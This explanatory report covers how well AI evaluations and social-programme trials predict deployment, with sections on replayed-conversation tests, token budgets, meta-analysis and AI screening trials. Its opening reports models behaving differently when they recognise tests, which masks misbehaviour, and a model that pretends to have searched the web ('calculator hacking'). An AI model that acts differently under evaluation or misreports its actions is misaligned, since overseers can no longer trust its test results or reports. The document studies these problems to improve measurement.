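Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Recent cards mostly report more evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of automated audit conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A judge produced these figures by scoring evidence from the models' internal signals. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's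 card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which also reports more signs of awareness than for GPT-6 Astra.

Readers can't tell from a higher share how far to adjust the other results. cheema objects that Anthropic's card gives almost no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. If awareness shaped 43% of conversations but changed the safety verdict in only 1%, the safety results would be nearly right.

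Anthropic had tried to measure this effect in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by suppressing the internal signals linked to awareness. The company reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful requests, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may therefore be somewhat less safe in real use than the tests suggested. Anthropic also offers another explanation: suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises harmful requests, in which case the suppression would have removed a safeguard that still works in real use.

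*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a case from an Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator refused to give an alignment assessment based on its tests because the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

### Tests built from past conversations

A developer can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model from users who allow such use, removes identifying information and cuts each conversation off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next answer, and another model checks it for misbehaviour. The share of bad answers is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

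The method made tests look much more like real use to GPT-5.2:

| | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that GPT-5.2 classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Answers in which it reasoned about how it was being overseen | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

Williams and colleagues compared forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour for releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the release.

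Across three releases, the forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation is easy to achieve, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A stricter test compares the forecasts with the assumption that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replayed conversations gave a better forecast than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but they were not more accurate overall.

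The method was more useful when behaviour changed. For kinds of behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 cases. The researchers could also compare it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, in 13 cases with changes this large. The method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, and the usual test in 7. A developer mainly needs a warning when a new model is about to get worse, so this advantage matters more than the average error.

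The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between their test system and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They believe they have since fixed the main cause, but they have not yet reported new forecasts to confirm this.

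Tool use remains hard to reproduce in tests because a programming assistant's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI uses another model to imitate the tools' replies. When that model had access to the original code and records of past replies, a model asked to pick out the real conversation did no better than chance. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that stronger models detect inconsistencies in such replies more easily, so a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may not seem realistic to the next.

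Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough for a rough independent check on OpenAI's figures.

Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. The researchers planned to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least 0.003% of conversations, which is also the upper bound that the rule of three gives after 100,000 conversations without a failure. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Testing one model's next answer also leaves out interaction among many agents, which was part of the July 2026 attack on the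 AI company Hugging Face.

### Tests that give a model too little computation

Safety tests can also miss a dangerous ability because the model stops before it can show it. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to control the cost. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Folkerts and colleagues in which AI agents' results on cyber-security tasks kept improving with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

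score = c + d × log₁₀(tokens)

Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. Suppose an agent solves 30% of the tasks with one million tokens, and each tenfold increase adds 15 points. A regulator who sees the 30% result may consider the agent harmless, but a well-funded attacker who allows 100 million tokens would get 60%. The gains have to shrink before the success rate reaches 100%, so evaluators cannot extrapolate the trend indefinitely.

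Users can also use more computation by repeating a task. An agent that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. The extra attempts help most when the user can easily tell which one worked, as with a program that either runs or crashes.

Other limits in the test can hide ability. Kirgis and colleagues report that adding missing tools often raised agents' results by more than 10%, and that a scoring error made one benchmark understate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. Some tests count a refusal as a failure, although the model may be able to do the task for a user who gets past the refusal. An evaluator therefore has to read the records of failed attempts and repeat the test with larger budgets before treating a low score as evidence of safety. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator has not found the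 limit of what the model can do.

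## How well past evaluations predict the next result

Researchers can help a hospital decide what to expect from an AI tool by treating evaluations as forecasts. They use a finished study to predict the result at the next site, wait for that result, and measure the error. After enough of these comparisons, they know how large the error usually is for such studies, even if they can't explain each error.

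### The interval for the next site

Results differ between sites partly because of sampling error, the luck of who took part and when. They also differ because the true effects differ, and this variation would remain even if every site had millions of participants. The random-effects model, a standard way to combine studies, separates the two:

Yᵢ = μ + ηᵢ + εᵢ

Yᵢ is the measured effect at site i, and μ is the average true effect across all sites. ηᵢ is the difference between the true effect at site i and that average, and εᵢ is the sampling error. As in the shrinkage formula, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects.

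Suppose a group of clinics tests an AI tool for referral letters. The average gain is 5 points with a standard error of 1, and τ is 4 points. Two different 95% intervals follow:

average across all clinics: 5 ± 1.96 × 1, or about 3 to 7

true effect at the next clinic: 5 ± 1.96 × √(1² + 4²), or about −3 to 13

The first interval applies to a health ministry that will install the tool everywhere, and the ministry can be confident of a gain. The second applies to a single clinic, which has about an 11% chance of getting worse letters. If four times as many clinics took part in trials, the standard error would fall to 0.5 and the first interval would narrow to between 4 and 6, which would help the ministry. The second interval would still run from about −3 to 13, so the extra trials would help the clinic little.

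Anyone who scores the forecast also has to allow for chance variation in the new clinic's trial. If that trial has a standard error of 3 points, the measured result could easily fall anywhere between −5 and 15.

Orr (2017) warns of the same problem in education, where a national trial can give an unbiased average for its schools but predict poorly for an individual district. A single trial is even easier to misread. *Meta-analysis with a single trial* points out that treating one trial's interval as the interval for the whole population assumes that τ is zero. If only one clinic had tested the tool and found a gain of 5 points with a standard error of 1, the interval for another clinic would run from about −6 to 16. This calculation includes τ twice because both clinics may differ from the average.

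Economists' published margins of error seem to have this fault in practice. In *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, Schorfheide and You (2025) used estimates from many original studies to predict the estimates from later ones, and found that the stated probabilities did not match how often the results occurred.

### One development programme as a forecast of another

*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure how well past evaluations predict the next result. It uses data from AidGrade, a non-profit that Eva Vivalt founded to collect evaluations of programmes in developing countries. The data cover 635 papers on 20 kinds of programme, including cash transfers, deworming, bed nets and small loans. Vivalt compared studies of the same kind of programme and outcome, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment.

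Collins, in *Generalisability*, gives the main results of the published article. For the median pair of programme and outcome, a prediction from one study to a similar one had the correct sign 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A simple prediction of effect size was typically wrong by about 249%. These figures are approximate because they changed as the analysis developed. In slides with the same title, Vivalt (2019) gives 67% and 215%.

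The slides also show why some programmes were more predictable than others:

| Average effect | Correct sign, small variation between studies | Medium variation | Large variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 69% | 54% | 53% |
| Medium | 77% | 62% | 53% |
| Large | 98% | 81% | 66% |

Past results predicted the sign of the next one at least 90% of the time for only a few combinations of programme and outcome, including bed nets against malaria and text-message reminders for attendance. For most outcomes of small loans and financial education, predictions of the sign were little better than chance. Sampling error accounted for only about 9% of the variation in results, so larger trials alone would not have made them much more predictable.

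Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics and charities, even after Vivalt adjusted for the number of participants. In the slides, the difference was about 0.06 standard deviations before the adjustment and 0.05 after it. Unlike in the Kenyan teacher trial, nobody randomly assigned these programmes to governments or charities, so governments may also have taken on harder cases.

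The published article reports that study characteristics can explain an appreciable part of the variation. The slides describe the improvement as modest, and it varied between combinations of intervention and outcome. For each combination, Vivalt chose the one characteristic that best fitted the results. In nine studies of deworming and children's weight, this reduced the variance between studies by about two thirds, which would make the interval for the next site about 43% narrower. In 36 studies of cash transfers and enrolment, the variance fell by only about a fifth. The winner's curse probably inflates the deworming figure, because the characteristic was chosen for its fit to only nine studies.

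Knowing where an evaluation took place seems to have helped little in predicting the next result. In *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, a discussion of her work, Vivalt replied to critics that she had found little or no effect of geography in the AidGrade data. She thought people put too much weight on whether an evaluation came from their own area and not enough on the details of how a programme was delivered. A clinic choosing an AI tool might likewise learn more from a distant clinic with similar staff and training than from a nearby one where both differ.

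### Large percentage errors and small effects

Part of the 249% error comes from dividing by small numbers. Suppose the forecast from one study is that a programme will raise enrolment by 3 points, and the next study finds a rise of 1 point. The error is 2 points, or 200% of the rise found. With a forecast of 12 points and a result of 10, the error would still be 2 points, but only 20%. If the second study found no effect, the percentage would be infinite. Many programmes have effects close to zero, so their percentage errors are large even when the forecasts are only slightly wrong.

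The same data look better on an absolute scale. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reuses Vivalt's earlier collection and predicts each paper's result from the other papers on the same programme and outcome. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations and the mean was 0.170. These predictions also had the advantage of drawing on several studies instead of one. An error of 0.093 is small for a programme with a large effect, but it could reverse the decision on one whose benefit barely covers its cost.

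*Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) combined seven randomised trials of programmes that offer small loans to poor households. Taken one by one, the trials seemed to disagree, but Meager used a random-effects model to estimate that about 60% of the variance in their results was sampling error. If the measured effects had a standard deviation of 5, for example, the true effects would have a standard deviation of only about 3.2 (5 × √0.4). The average effects on household businesses and spending were probably small and possibly negligible.

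This result is compatible with Vivalt's finding that the sign of the effect is hard to predict for small loans. When the true effects are close to zero, luck and minor local differences decide whether a trial comes out positive or negative. Someone who forecast "little change" for an eighth site could still be nearly right. That forecast would be useful to a lender because it is a reason not to expect the loans to transform people's incomes.

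Combining studies does not remove the bias that arises when disappointing results go unpublished. The economist Kasy and his co-authors describe methods that correct an average for selective publication and reweight past estimates to suit a new setting. Some of these methods work with as few as three studies. In their examples, the corrected average was 12% to 21% of the simple average, so an interval centred on the simple average could miss the result at almost every new site.

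Selection affects the estimated size of an effect more than its sign. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* examines 16 public collections of research results and concludes that most statistically significant findings appear to have the correct sign. That conclusion applies to each study's own setting, whereas Vivalt's 61% is for predicting the result in the next setting.

### Forecasts by people

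Managers usually ask experienced people what to expect rather than calculate an interval, and researchers have begun to score those predictions too. Before publishing their comparison of nudges in journals and in government, DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people to predict the average effect in the government trials. The actual average was 1.4 percentage points. The participants knew how the comparison worked and had seen three of the nudges.

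| Forecasters | Number | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who had run no field experiments | 86 | 5.0 points |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 42 | 3.5 points |
| Staff of nudge units | 28 | 1.95 points |

Nudge-unit staff came closest, but they did much worse on the academic trials. Their median forecast for those was 3.3 points, compared with 6 across all participants and a measured average of 8.7. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that each group relied too heavily on the results it usually saw. Staff at an AI company may similarly be good at predicting the result of the next internal test but poor at predicting what happens when the system is used in a hospital.

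Knowing the average effect also did not mean people could pick the best nudge. Across 14 examples, forecasts and results were positively correlated, but the correlation could easily have been due to chance. Experienced forecasters did no better at this than the others. With so few examples, the test could have missed a real ability.

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts before their results are known. People had made 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite a good guide to which effects would be larger.

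Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in a study's own field gave no further advantage. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Some forecasters did consistently well across studies, so an organisation could look for them by keeping records of past forecasts. Those records would be a better basis for choosing advisers than confidence.

Simple models are a useful check on expert predictions. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists were consistently no better than simple models, and often worse. They overestimated how well interventions work and how often published findings hold up when repeated. Experts made a similar mistake about METR's developers, expecting AI to save them nearly 40% of their time when it actually slowed them down.

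### Forecasts by language models

A language model can predict a study's result from its plan for a few cents. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned their results from a journal. The same review describes a 2025 test in which language models also predicted the outcomes of economic field experiments, but were less accurate when gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved.

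Some researchers have a model imitate an experiment's participants instead of asking it to predict the effect directly. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies absent from the training data, their best model matched the spread of human answers 26% better than the same model before finetuning, and 13% better than GPT-4o.

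A model can closely match human answers and still misjudge how much a treatment changes them, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) suggests. For example, reading a leaflet might raise people's support for a policy from 60% to 62%, while a model predicts a rise from 60% to 70%. Both of the model's figures are within 8 points of the real ones, but it predicts an effect of 10 points when the true effect is 2.

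Vivalt's 2026 paper tests direct forecasts of the effect. She gave six models the registered plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, whose results first became public in 2026. The models had no internet access and had to give an average forecast and a range for each question. The main sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers. For the 21 papers released from May onwards, the typical errors were:

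| Forecast | Model's knowledge or training data ends | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.146 standard deviations |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.150 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.173 |
| Average effect in the other papers | – | 0.187 |
| No effect in any study | – | 0.200 |

The root mean squared error gives extra weight to large misses. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for the average of the other papers. The median alone makes Astra look more impressive than it was, because most of the effects were small and even a forecaster who always predicted "no effect" would have done fairly well. On the measure in the table, Astra's errors were about 22% smaller than those of the simple average, which is a useful gain.

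As with programming benchmarks, the main threat to such tests is contamination. A paper can be new even though its results appeared earlier in a talk, summary or draft. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and excluded those papers. She also prompted the models for any results already in their training data. They output none for the papers she kept but some for papers she had excluded, so at least some results had leaked and the models could identify them.

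The dates in the table are further evidence against a leak. Opus 4.6 did almost as well as Astra, although Opus 4.6's training data ended eight months earlier, so anything that leaked in those months cannot have helped Astra much. GPT-5.1 beat both simple forecasts even though its knowledge ended more than a year and a half before the papers appeared. Vivalt also removed each model's most accurate forecasts, up to about half the papers, and the models still beat the average of the remaining papers. These checks can't completely rule out a leak, but leaks are unlikely to explain the whole result.

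The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. The actual share was between 75% and 83% for five of the six models, and 65% for GPT-5.1. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so a funder could use the ranges to find the questions on which a new trial would add the most information.

The sample probably makes the models look more accurate than they would be on other studies. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions, and only about one in ten had a reported result that matched the question closely enough and could be converted to a common scale. She had also chosen studies with detailed plans, and studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast. Forecasts for a programme that is still a vague idea are likely to have larger errors.

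The models were also predicting what a trial would find, so even a perfect forecast could miss the deployment effect.

### Few comparable trials of AI systems

The intervals for the referral-letter tool were based on a known value of τ. Estimating τ well requires many comparable trials, which few AI systems have. Suppose only three clinics had tested the tool, each with so many patients that sampling error was negligible, and their effects averaged 5 points with a standard deviation of 4. An interval that allows for the uncertainty about τ would run from about −15 to 25. Even if the three results were close together, they would be weak evidence that a fourth would agree.

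Product updates widen the interval further. Suppose the original clinics tested one version of the tool, and the next clinic will get another whose effect typically differs by 5 points in either direction. The variance of this difference adds to the rest, and the interval becomes 5 ± 1.96 × √(1² + 4² + 5²), or about −8 to 18. If updates usually improve the tool, the centre of the interval should also move up. Deworming tablets change far less between studies, so Vivalt's error rates may be too low for AI products. They could also be too high for a narrow tool that the supplier keeps fixed and installs in similar clinics.

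Outsiders can already check how accurate some AI forecasts have been. OpenAI has predicted misbehaviour from replayed conversations for several releases, and technology companies can compare thousands of A/B tests on the same product. These records can show how well one company predicts its own product's behaviour, but they provide little evidence about patients' health or pupils' learning.

For those outcomes, a buyer has to borrow information from other tools. *Meta-analysis with a single trial* does this in medicine, using a large database of past trial reviews to estimate how much treatment effects usually vary and applying that estimate to a new treatment with only one trial. A similar database for AI would need to include failed and unpublished trials, and to record the model version, the users and the support they had in each trial. Until one exists, a buyer with a single trial must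 choose a value for τ by judgement, and should check whether the decision would change if that value were twice as large.

Language models could also forecast the result, but their good record on economic trials may not carry over to new AI products. If a model's training ended before a product's release, its training data won't show what the product can do. That data may also include years of suppliers' announcements and reports of successful pilots, which could make the model's forecasts too high for the same reason that academics overestimated the effects of nudges.

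## Study designs that predict deployment better

Researchers can reduce forecast errors by making a study more like the deployment it is meant to predict. No design does this for every cause of the gap, so an evaluator usually has to combine several:

| Design | Cause it addresses | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Draw trial sites by lot from all future sites | Early sites that gain unusually much | Sites that refuse to take part |
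| Test with ordinary staff and budgets | Weaker delivery after the pilot | Shortages that appear only when everyone hires |
| Randomise whole groups, or the share of people treated | Spillovers between users and non-users | Effects that reach every group |
| Run the model silently on live data | Changed inputs and badly set thresholds | People's reactions to the output |
| Release in stages and keep a random group without the tool | Novelty effects and slow harms | Effects on the group without the tool |
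| Measure after release | Rare failures and new kinds of request | Not knowing what would have happened without the tool |

### Ordinary sites and ordinary staff

Suppose a health service wants to give its 400 clinics an AI assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages for clerks to edit and send. If it asks for 20 volunteers, the most enthusiastic clinics will come forward. It could instead group all 400 by size and region and choose 20 at random from across those groups. A random draw tends to balance even features nobody thought of, while the reweighting formula corrects only for measured features.

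The draw loses some of this advantage when clinics refuse to take part. If 8 of the 20 decline, and the assistant would save ten minutes a day in the other 12 but nothing in those 8, the trial will show a saving of ten minutes, although the average for all 20 would be six.

In *Will It Scale?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Al-Ubaydli and List argue that researchers should test a programme from the start under the conditions it would face at scale, which they call "option C". A conventional trial compares option A, no programme, with option B, the programme under the best conditions. When List and colleagues opened a preschool in Chicago Heights to test a curriculum, they recruited teachers who would normally work in such a district, because thousands of schools could not hire only outstanding ones. A few of the recruits were outstanding anyway, so the researchers could also see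 how the curriculum worked in the best case.

Al-Ubaydli and List also describe a smart thermostat from Opower and Honeywell that was expected to save a lot of energy. It did not do so at scale because most customers undid the energy-saving settings. A trial in which customers chose their own settings would have shown this before the launch.

In its trial of the AI assistant, the health service could send the supplier's own trainers to half of the clinics and give the other half the short online course that all 400 clinics would eventually get. If the assistant fails in both groups, the product is probably at fault. If it fails only with the online course, the service knows it has to pay for better training.

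Option C makes the first trial more expensive, and Al-Ubaydli and List worry that funders will give such large sums only to famous researchers at elite institutions. It also cannot reproduce every condition of wide use, such as the teacher shortage that followed California's class-size cuts.

### Randomising whole groups

If clerks in the same clinic share AI-written templates, the comparison group gets part of the treatment. The service can prevent this by randomising whole clinics instead of individual clerks, but the trial then needs more clerks, because those in the same clinic tend to have similar results. With 20 clerks per clinic and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the correction for related test questions gives 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the trial needs 2.9 times as many clerks.

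Randomising clinics does not account for effects that spread from one clinic to another. To measure those, the service could give the assistant to a larger share of clinics in some regions than in others, as the French job-placement experiment did with jobseekers. It would need many regions for a precise estimate, and the comparison would still miss changes that affected the whole country.

### Running a model silently

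In silent running, software processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). They first ran it on past scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. It flagged 6.5% of the women for recall, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader. They then ran it silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites in London.

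| | Screening service 1 | Screening service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software at first | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Flagged by the first human reader in the same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Flagged by the software with a new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |

The software still ranked the scans well, with an area under the curve of 0.98 on both old and new scans. But the researchers had set its threshold on data from 2016, and scans from 2023 tended to get higher scores. There had been a sign of this in the older data, where the software flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those scanned on the older model.

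Silent running revealed the problem before the software caused any woman to be recalled unnecessarily. It also showed that the national computer system could not store the software's results automatically. However, the new cases included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to compare detection rates reliably. The study also could not show whether radiologists would follow the software's recommendations.

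### A staged release of an AI assistant

The health service with 400 clinics can combine several of these designs in one release. It first chooses as its main outcome the share of patients who contact the clinic again about the same problem within 14 days, which is currently 20%. Clerks' time would be easier to measure, but a useless reply can save clerks time and still lead the patient to contact the clinic again. The service also has a panel of clinicians check for dangerous replies.

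A lottery decides the order in which clinics get the assistant, and the clinics still without it form the comparison group. Each clinic answers 500 messages a month. In the table, a stage can "reliably" detect a change if it has 80% power to do so:

| Stage | Clinics with the assistant | Clinics without it | Length | Smallest change in repeat contacts it can reliably detect | Expected dangerous replies if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
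|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running at 20 clinics | 0 | 400 | 1 month | None | 1 (unsent) |
| Early release | 20 | 380 | 1 month | 2.8 points | 1 |
| Half of all clinics | 200 | 200 | 3 months | 1.2 points | 30 |
| Wide release with a holdback | 360 | 40 | 12 months | 1.9 points | 216 |

The detectable changes come from the standard error of the difference, in percentage points:

standard error = √[(16 + 1,600/n) × (1/clinics with + 1/clinics without)]

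Here n is the number of messages per clinic during the stage. The 16 is the variance between clinics, assuming their true rates of repeat contact have a standard deviation of 4 points, and 1,600/n is the chance variation within a clinic. The smallest change that a stage can detect with 80% power is 2.8 times the standard error.

During silent running, the panel reads 3,000 of the 10,000 drafts. If it finds no dangerous ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of dangerous drafts. This stage can also reveal slow responses or messages in languages the assistant handles badly, but it cannot show whether clerks will correct a bad draft or send it unread.

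The early release can reveal such habits and any large harm, but it would miss a real improvement of 2 points about half the time. The next stage, with half of all clinics, gives the most precise estimate of the average effect. Three months may still be too short to show whether clerks get careless or patients start sending more messages.

A holdback is a randomly chosen group that does not get the tool when everyone else does. By comparing the 40 holdback clinics with the rest, the service can check whether the benefit lasts for a year. The comparison cannot reveal harm that also reaches the holdback clinics. For example, if the assistant sends more patients to regional hospitals, waiting times will rise for patients of all 400 clinics. The study can also miss very rare failures, because the final year covers only about 2 million messages.

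The service writes down its stopping rule before the first stage. In the early release, the panel reads all 10,000 replies, and the service withdraws the assistant if the panel finds four or more dangerous ones. If dangerous replies occurred at a tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000, the service would have about a 2% chance of withdrawing the assistant, compared with 99% at ten times that rate.

The service moves on from the early release only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in repeat contacts excludes a rise of more than 3 points. It expands beyond half of the clinics only if the whole interval at that stage is below zero, indicating a reduction. Analysts examine this outcome only once per stage, at the end. If they checked the accumulating data five times at the usual 5% threshold, an assistant with no effect would have about a 14% chance of producing a statistically significant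 result.

After release, the service keeps tracking the kinds of messages it receives, the share of drafts that clerks change, and reported incidents. If one of these figures changes suddenly, the service knows where to look, but it needs the holdback to find out whether the assistant caused the change. It can also replay recent conversations to test a new model, as OpenAI does.

### Breast-cancer screening in Sweden and Germany

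AI-supported breast-cancer screening is one of the best examples of a benefit that held up in real use. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

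*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results at screening. The last row comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
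| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%) than those without it, with 44% fewer readings. Recalls also increased, but that could be due to chance.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The trial used interval cancers as its main outcome because finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily a benefit. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the woman, and the single readings might have missed dangerous ones. The researchers decided in advance to count AI as no worse if the confidence interval excluded an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers. The estimate was a 12% decrease, with a confidence interval from a 35% decrease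 to an 18% increase, so AI narrowly met that standard. The trial therefore does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, although The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* links AI to fewer of them.

Like the staged release, MASAI had a planned safety check, which took place when the researchers had results for about 80,000 women. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report that detection had not declined and that the trial continued.

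The German study, PRAIM, followed AI in everyday use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software labelled clearly unsuspicious scans "normal". If it rated a scan highly suspicious but the radiologist judged the scan harmless, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

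Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read the scans labeled normal in the AI viewer and switched to their old software for the others, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. The comparison group therefore received more of the suspicious scans. This made AI look less useful than it was, because women with suspicious scans are more likely to have cancer.

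The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave more weight to cases that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the radiologists involved and the software's label:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

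More than half of the reported 18% gain in detection therefore depends on the adjustment, which also reversed the result for recalls. As a check, the researchers applied the method to a fake treatment and found almost no effect, but the confidence interval ran from −10% to 12%. The adjustment sorted scans into only two groups, normal and other. If radiologists avoided the AI viewer for the most suspicious scans in the "other" group, the adjusted figure may still be too low.

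In the AI group, radiologists found 204 cancers after an alert made them reconsider a scan they had judged harmless. This count does not depend on comparing the two groups. It amounts to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0, though the second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Results on interval cancers are still to come. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which sells the software.

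Several features of screening helped these results hold up. Radiologists answer one narrow question about a standard set of images, and a biopsy can later confirm a suspicion. Both countries already had two radiologists read each scan, so AI fitted into an existing routine that included a further check before recall. The trials also measured cancers in the women the programmes serve, rather than the software's accuracy on stored images. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts this with a trial of open-ended diagnosis in which GPT-4 scored 92% alone, while doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it.

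Other countries cannot assume they will get the same benefit. The Straits Times reports that MASAI used one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Nobody has yet measured the effect on deaths from breast cancer. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England is starting its own trial with nearly 700,000 women over three years.

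### Two social programmes retested at scale

An organisation can also learn what to change from a trial at scale. The Indian charity Pratham developed Teaching at the Right Level, in which teachers group children by what they can already read or calculate instead of by age. The method raised test scores in early trials with the charity's own assistants. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2017) describes several attempts to bring it into government schools.

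Training government teachers and giving them materials had little effect during the school year in Bihar and Uttarakhand, because most teachers kept to the official syllabus. But government teachers in Bihar raised scores when they used the method in a summer camp, so they could teach this way. In Haryana, the programme therefore set aside time for the method in the school day and had officials supervise it. Reading scores rose by about 0.15 standard deviations, though mathematics scores did not rise. In Uttar Pradesh, Pratham's staff and volunteers ran short, intensive camps inside schools, and scores rose by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. A single trial in Bihar's ordinary classrooms would have suggested that the method does not work in government schools.

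No Lean Season in Bangladesh had the opposite outcome. It offered poor rural households money to send someone to find work elsewhere in the months before the harvest, when food is scarce. In the original experiment, published by Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak in 2014, an $8.50 incentive led 22% of households to send someone who would otherwise have stayed, and their families ate better. The charity Evidence Action then offered loans for the same purpose in hundreds of villages and kept a randomised comparison group. In 2017 the programme did not increase migration. Evidence Action revised and retested it, then closed it in 2019, citing the evidence and problems with its local partner.

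*Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) attributes the failure largely to loan officers who favoured people already planning to travel. Without the comparison group, Evidence Action would have seen many borrowers leave for work and might have concluded that the loans were the reason.

### The 2026 guidelines for AI trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes 33 recommendations, including that researchers keep the model version fixed, report the model's settings and prompts, and check whether any change to the system during the trial affected the results. A supplier can update a model without telling anyone, so the product name alone does not identify the version tested.

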